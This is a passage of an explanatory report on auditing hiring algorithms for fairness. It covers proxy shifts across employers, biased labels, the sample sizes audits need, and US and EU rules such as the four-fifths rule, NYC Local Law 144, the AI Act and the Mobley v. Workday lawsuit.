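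But the same calculation also clears the screen at the first target, where the screen is right about only 40% of people with a break. The weighted accuracy is 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 60% = 52%, again the same as for women. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that even a very poor model will pass if it ignores group membership and people with the same features have the same chance of a good outcome in every group. An auditor who finds that features explain a gap still has to check whether the model uses those features correctly.

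An auditor can also make the opposite mistake and trust a small gap calculated from biased outcomes. Sariola, Button and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Illusion of Fairness*, using data from an earlier field experiment in which researchers sent 40,208 fictitious résumés to American employers. The applicants were comparable apart from age, but 19% of the younger ones received a callback, compared with 14% of the middle-aged and older ones.

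Sariola and colleagues trained models to predict callbacks after deleting some rejected older applicants from the training data so that both age groups had equal callback rates. They measured the gap between the groups' false positive rates, or how often a model recommends someone whose label is "no callback". When they tested against the employers' original decisions, a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) had a gap of 3.1 percentage points in favour of older applicants.

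The researchers then estimated which decisions had depended most on age and changed those labels until callback rates were equal in the test data too. The same model now had a gap of 4.2 points in favour of younger applicants, and a neural network had a gap of 9.5 points. Only the test labels had changed, not the models or their recommendations.

They also resampled the data until 90% of younger and 10% of older applicants spoke Spanish, which turned a skill that raised callback rates into a proxy for age. With the original labels, the random forest then favoured older applicants by about 8 points, and with the repaired labels it favoured younger applicants by 14.5. This comparison is less secure because the repair makes callback rates equal, but if Spanish is useful in the job, a fair employer would call back more people from the group that speaks it more often.

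The repaired labels are still estimates, since the applicants are fictitious and have no job performance to observe. But the experiment shows that biased labels can reverse the direction of a measured gap.

### How many people does a test need?

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, explain how to choose sample sizes for fairness metrics based on counts of correct and incorrect decisions. Suppose a screen passes 80% of qualified men and 70% of qualified women. An auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting this 10-point gap, at the usual 5% significance level. With equal numbers of men and women, the standard formula gives

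n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) / 0.1² ≈ 290

for each sex. This counts only qualified people, because a true positive rate ignores everyone else. If 60% of applicants are qualified, the auditor needs outcomes for about 970 applicants in total. If only 20% are, the number rises to 2,900.

Other questions need different samples.

| What the auditor wants to detect | Qualified women | Qualified men |
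|---|---|---|
| A 10-point gap, with equal numbers of men and women | 290 | 290 |
| The same gap, with four qualified men for every qualified woman | 196 | 784 |
| The same gap in any of 12 monthly samples, allowing for repeated testing | 508 a month | 508 a month |
| The growth of the career-break gap from 20 to 30 points | 443 at each site | 443 at each site |

Extra data on the larger group can't fully make up for a lack of data on the smaller one. With fewer than about 165 qualified women, no number of men would give the auditor an 80% chance of detecting the gap.

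A small employer will rarely have enough people to detect a gap reliably. With 20 qualified men and 20 qualified women, its chance of detecting a real 10-point gap is about 11%. If it observes a 10-point gap in favour of men, the 95% confidence interval runs from 17 points in favour of women to 37 in favour of men. The employer can't reasonably call this result a pass. It should report the interval, which shows the wide range of gaps consistent with the data.

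Even the most extreme result may be inconclusive for a very small group, as *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) points out. If a screen rejects 80% of all applicants, it would reject every member of a group of 13 by chance about 5.5% of the time, so that outcome would not be significant at the 5% level. Whether a difference is detected also depends on the test. In simulations with 500 people, *FairTree* (2026) found that one kind of test could reliably detect a difference when the minority made up only 20% of the sample, while another was unlikely to detect it at any minority size.

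Monitoring after deployment has the same problem, and larger samples take longer to collect. An employer that sees outcomes for 50 qualified people of each sex per year would need almost six years to collect 290 of each. By then, the work and the applicants may have changed. Combining data from those years assumes that the gap has been stable, which is what the employer wanted to find out. Combining data from similar employers is faster but assumes that the gap is the same across them. Frequent testing also makes false alarms more likely. With 12 independent monthly tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46% even if no gap exists.

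Some figures are available much sooner. An employer can track selection rates and how common career breaks are in each group as soon as people apply, which would reveal the second career-break shift but not the first. Schrouff and colleagues suggest that a hospital could first run a model without letting it influence decisions. An employer could similarly record the screen's scores while recruiters choose without seeing them, and so obtain outcomes for some people the screen would have rejected.

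This would also allow a smaller test. Detecting the change in the fairness gap takes 443 qualified women and 443 qualified men at each site, but detecting its cause, the change in how people with a break perform, takes only about 42 people with a break at each site. An employer that knows which proxy it is worried about should therefore test that proxy's relation to performance directly. A firm that hires 20 people a year, of whom perhaps five have had a break, would still struggle to find 42, so it would probably have to rely on trials at other employers with similar work.

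## What do hiring law and audit rules require when the applicant population changes?

An employer with too few staff to run its own trial may want to rely on another firm's results. American employers had the same problem with written tests, and in 1978 four federal agencies set conditions for borrowing such results in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. One of those agencies voted in December 2026 to rescind the Guidelines' selection standards. Newer rules in New York City and the European Union cover automated screens directly. They differ in whose data an auditor must use and whether anyone must check that scores still predict performance.

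### The four-fifths rule

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employment discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It also covers disparate impact, where a practice that looks neutral excludes one group more than another. Raghavan and Kim explain in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* that a disparate-impact case has three steps. The plaintiff first shows that a practice disproportionately screens out a protected group. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related for the position and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that would meet the employer's needs.

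The four-fifths rule, the source of the 0.8 warning line for impact ratios, belongs to the first step. The agencies used it as a rule of thumb for deciding which employers to investigate, and courts have generally not adopted it as a legal test. One reason is that it ignores sample size. In an example by Raghavan and Kim, two firms, one with 100 applicants of each sex and the other with 10, each select 30% of men and 20% of women, a ratio of 0.67. If the smaller firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the rule would have indicated adverse impact against men. Even at the larger firm, chance alone would produce a gap of that size about one time in ten.

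The ratio also depends on how selective the employer is. Suppose women's scores average a fifth of a standard deviation below men's. A threshold that passes half of the men passes 42% of the women, a ratio of 0.84. If applications increase during a slump and the employer raises the threshold until only 10% of men pass, 6.9% of women pass. The ratio falls to 0.69, which is below the warning line, even though neither group's scores have changed.

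In the career-break example, the ratio is 0.67 at both the source and the first target, so the first step of a lawsuit would have the same result at both. The second step would differ, because the employer has to justify the screen for the position in question. It could show that breaks predict performance at the source, but it couldn't show this at the first target. Disparate-impact law can therefore address a change in what a proxy predicts, even though the four-fifths rule can't detect one. But the employer has to defend the screen only if the first step reveals a disparity. At the second target, men have breaks as often as women, so the ratio is 1 and the employer wouldn't have to show that the screen is job-related.

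Developers often use the rule as a target while building a model. According to Raghavan and Kim, they compare selection rates, remove the inputs that contribute to a disparity, and repeat until the model passes. This can reduce a developer's legal risk without making the model fairer in use. Developers also run these tests on their own data, not on the applicants of the employer that buys the model.

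### Borrowing another employer's evidence

If a selection procedure had an adverse impact, the Guidelines expected the employer to validate it, for example by showing that scores correlated with job performance. Section 7 let an employer use another firm's study on three conditions:

- The study clearly showed that the procedure was valid.
- Job analyses at both firms showed that staff did substantially the same main work.
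- The study examined fairness for each race, sex and ethnic group that was a significant part of the borrower's labour market.

The borrower still couldn't rely on the study if other differences were likely to affect validity significantly.

These conditions are close to those statisticians later wrote down for transferring a prediction. If career breaks matter at one site only because its software changes often, the two sites' job analyses might still show the same main work. The pace of software change would count as one of the "other differences" that rule out borrowing only if someone realised that it mattered.

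The Guidelines' definition of unfairness also went beyond selection rates: a procedure could be unfair if one group typically scored lower and the difference in scores was not reflected in job performance. The career-break screen would meet that definition at the first target, where women pass less often than men but would perform as well. An employer with data on outcomes could show this.

As an exception, a small employer could use a borrowed study that hadn't examined fairness if it couldn't feasibly examine fairness itself, but only until better evidence became available. The Guidelines set no expiry date for validity studies, but they told employers to consider changes in the job and the labour market when judging whether a study was out of date.

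Like any other test that needs outcomes, validation lacks them for rejected applicants. Psychologists call this restriction of range, because staff cover only part of the range of applicants' scores. They use statistical corrections to estimate the correlation among all applicants by extrapolating from the people hired. The career-break screen rejects everyone with a break, so its users have no data on such people to extrapolate from.

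### The federal retreat

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, now opposes the Guidelines. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to end the use of disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring, *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). The order directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority (JURIST, *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies*, 2026). The EEOC cited the order when it stopped investigating these cases (Epstein Becker Green, *The Death of Disparate Impact*).

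The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion from June, states the supporters' case most fully. It mainly argues that liability for unequal results pushes employers to make decisions by race. In New Haven, white firefighters did better than others on a promotion exam, and the city discarded the results for fear of a disparate-impact lawsuit. The Supreme Court held in 2009 that discarding them was itself unlawful discrimination. The opinion argues that employers always face this pressure because nearly every hiring practice affects some group more than another. It also objects to the burden of validation, where the Guidelines list 34 essential items of documentation for a study that correlates scores with performance. It concludes that selection procedures are presumptively job-related, and that an employer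 need only show that a practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid purpose.

Critics reply that disparate-impact law is one of the few checks on hiring screens that nobody can explain. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that the 1964 Act applies the right test to a machine that scores résumés, which is whether it measures what the job requires. She adds that automated tools can reject qualified people for reasons even the employer can't adequately explain, and that their data may not represent all workers. According to Epstein Becker Green, Kalpana Kotagal, the EEOC's only Democratic commissioner, also objected to the end of investigations because AI hiring tools can have built-in biases.

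When a screen moves to a new employer, the dispute is largely about who has to produce evidence. Under the Guidelines, an employer whose screen had an adverse impact had to show that it predicted performance. Under the Justice Department's reading, it would be enough that career breaks could plausibly matter. A plaintiff at the first target could still try to prove that an equally effective alternative exists. Selecting people regardless of breaks is such an alternative, because it would produce the same share of good performers there (60%) with an impact ratio of 1. But to prove this, the plaintiff would need outcomes for people with breaks, whom the employer has never hired, and the Office of Legal Counsel would reject the claim if the alternative's effectiveness were reasonably debatable.

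The Justice Department's opinion does not have the force of law, according to Crowell & Moring. It also leaves private lawsuits and state-law claims in place, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). Agencies have nevertheless acted on it. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, deleted references to the Guidelines from its hiring regulations but still requires selection procedures to be job-related and based on sound job analysis. The change took effect on July 31 and has limited practical impact on private employers, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*.

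TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* reports that the EEOC voted 2–1 on December 8, 2026, to rescind the Guidelines' selection standards, including the four-fifths rule, and that disparate-impact liability under Title VII remained. The professional association SHRM describes the measure as a final rule in *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). Employers can still face the three-step lawsuit, but they are losing the agency's detailed guidance on what counts as adequate evidence, including evidence from another employer.

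The same day, the commission voted to stop collecting annual figures on the race, ethnicity and sex of large companies' workers. According to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026), the chair, Andrea Lucas, said that companies had used the data to justify hiring by race or sex and that investigators could still subpoena figures. Kotagal said that discrimination would become harder to prove. The figures describe staff, not applicants, so they couldn't have shown a proxy shift, but they helped investigators decide which employers to examine.

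### New York City's annual audits

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to automated tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions about hiring or promotion. Since July 2023, an employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, but not by age or disability.

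Auditors normally use historical data from the tool's use, which may come from several employers. An employer can rely on an audit of pooled data if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. A new customer can therefore adopt the tool based on results from other firms' applicants. Unlike the Guidelines' borrowing rule, the city's rules don't require the jobs or the labour markets to be similar.

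Pooling hid disparities between positions in the pymetrics data, and it can also hide a disparity at a small employer that contributes its own records. Suppose other firms supply 4,900 women and 4,900 men, of whom the screen selects 57% and 60%, a ratio of 0.95. A small employer adds 100 women and 100 men, of whom the screen selects 30 and 60. The employer's ratio is 0.5, but the pooled ratio only drops to 0.94.

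For tools that produce a score instead of a decision, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. Employers may set a much higher threshold. In the example where women's scores average a fifth of a standard deviation lower than men's, the ratio of women's share to men's would be about 0.85 in the audit, but about 0.7 if an employer interviewed only the top tenth.

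The law requires no figures that involve job performance and sets no ratio that a tool must reach. Repeating the audit each year can reveal a change in who applies, or in how common a proxy is in each group, but not a change in what the proxy predicts.

Enforcement has also been weak. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that the state comptroller called the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". The comptroller's audit, published in December 2025, found that the city had misrouted complaints and reviewed employers' posted audits only superficially. The responsible department has agreed to carry out most of the audit's recommendations. Fines can reach $1,500 for each day of unlawful use after a first violation.

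### Illinois and Connecticut

State laws that prohibit discriminatory results apply whether or not a tool has been audited. Mills reports that since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in employment decisions where it has a discriminatory effect. The relevant population is therefore the employer's own applicants, regardless of what a vendor found in other populations.

Under Connecticut's SB 5, an employer's use of an automated tool has been no defence against a discrimination claim since October 1, 2026. The state's human rights commission may consider evidence of anti-bias testing, but testing doesn't automatically protect the employer. The commission could reasonably give less weight to a test on another firm's applicants, though Mills doesn't indicate that it must. From October 2027, employers will also have to disclose a tool's purpose, the categories of data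 it uses and how it assesses people. An applicant might then learn that a screen uses career history, but not whether career history predicts performance at that employer.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act classifies systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. The requirements for these systems were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment in force since July postponed them to December 2, 2027.

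Of the rules discussed here, Article 10(4) addresses the move to a new population most directly. It requires the data used to train, validate and test a system to take account of the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" where the provider intends it to be used. A vendor that trained a hiring screen in Germany and sells it in Latvia would have to consider how the two labour markets differ. Under Article 42, a system trained and tested on data reflecting that setting is presumed to comply with Article 10(4).

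If the provider describes that setting broadly, the data could reflect it as a whole and still misrepresent many individual employers. For example, "recruitment of warehouse staff in the EU" includes firms where postcodes predict tenure and firms where they don't. The provision applies "to the extent required by the intended purpose" and doesn't require a separate test at each customer.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and consistent performance throughout the system's life. Providers must state accuracy levels in the instructions for use and monitor performance after sale. Accuracy depends on outcomes, so in principle these duties cover a change in what a proxy predicts. The career-break screen, for example, would be hard to call consistent, because its accuracy drops from 62.5% at the source to 55% at the first target.

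But a provider that monitored only the people hired would miss this drop. The Act doesn't specify a fairness metric or explicitly require anyone to find out how rejected applicants would have performed. Article 15's effect on hiring will probably depend on technical standards and on whether regulators accept accuracy among hired staff as sufficient evidence.

### Mobley v. Workday

A lawsuit in California may produce evidence that no audit rule requires. Derek Mobley sued Workday in 2023, saying that employers using its software had rejected him for more than 100 positions. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed applicants to pursue age-discrimination claims together. More than 15,000 have joined, according to Mills.

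On June 22, 2026, Judge Rita Lin let most of the plaintiffs' newer claims against Workday go ahead, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). She held that California's discrimination law could apply to applicants in other states because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters. She also refused to dismiss a claim that the software screens out people with disabilities through "proxy indicators" such as gaps in employment. She dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. She did not decide whether any of the allegations are true.

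Workday calls the claims false. It says that its tools don't make hiring decisions, that they consider only qualifications and not protected traits, and that it tests them rigorously. Leaving out protected traits would not be enough to refute the claim about employment gaps, because a gap can reveal an illness that the applicant never mentions. Whether a gap is a legitimate criterion depends on the job, so evidence on this claim could help show whether the proxy is linked to job performance.

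On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the court to break up the group of age claims, which would leave applicants to sue individually. A hearing is set for March 9, 2027. The June opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel doesn't directly affect these claims because it expressly does not address age discrimination.

If the claims stay together and reach trial, the parties may have to analyse one vendor's recommendations across many employers. This could show whether differences between age groups are similar everywhere or concentrated at certain employers, but records of recommendations alone would not explain why the differences vary. To find out whether an employment gap predicts performance at one employer but not at another, the court would need the employers' personnel records, including some on people hired despite a gap.
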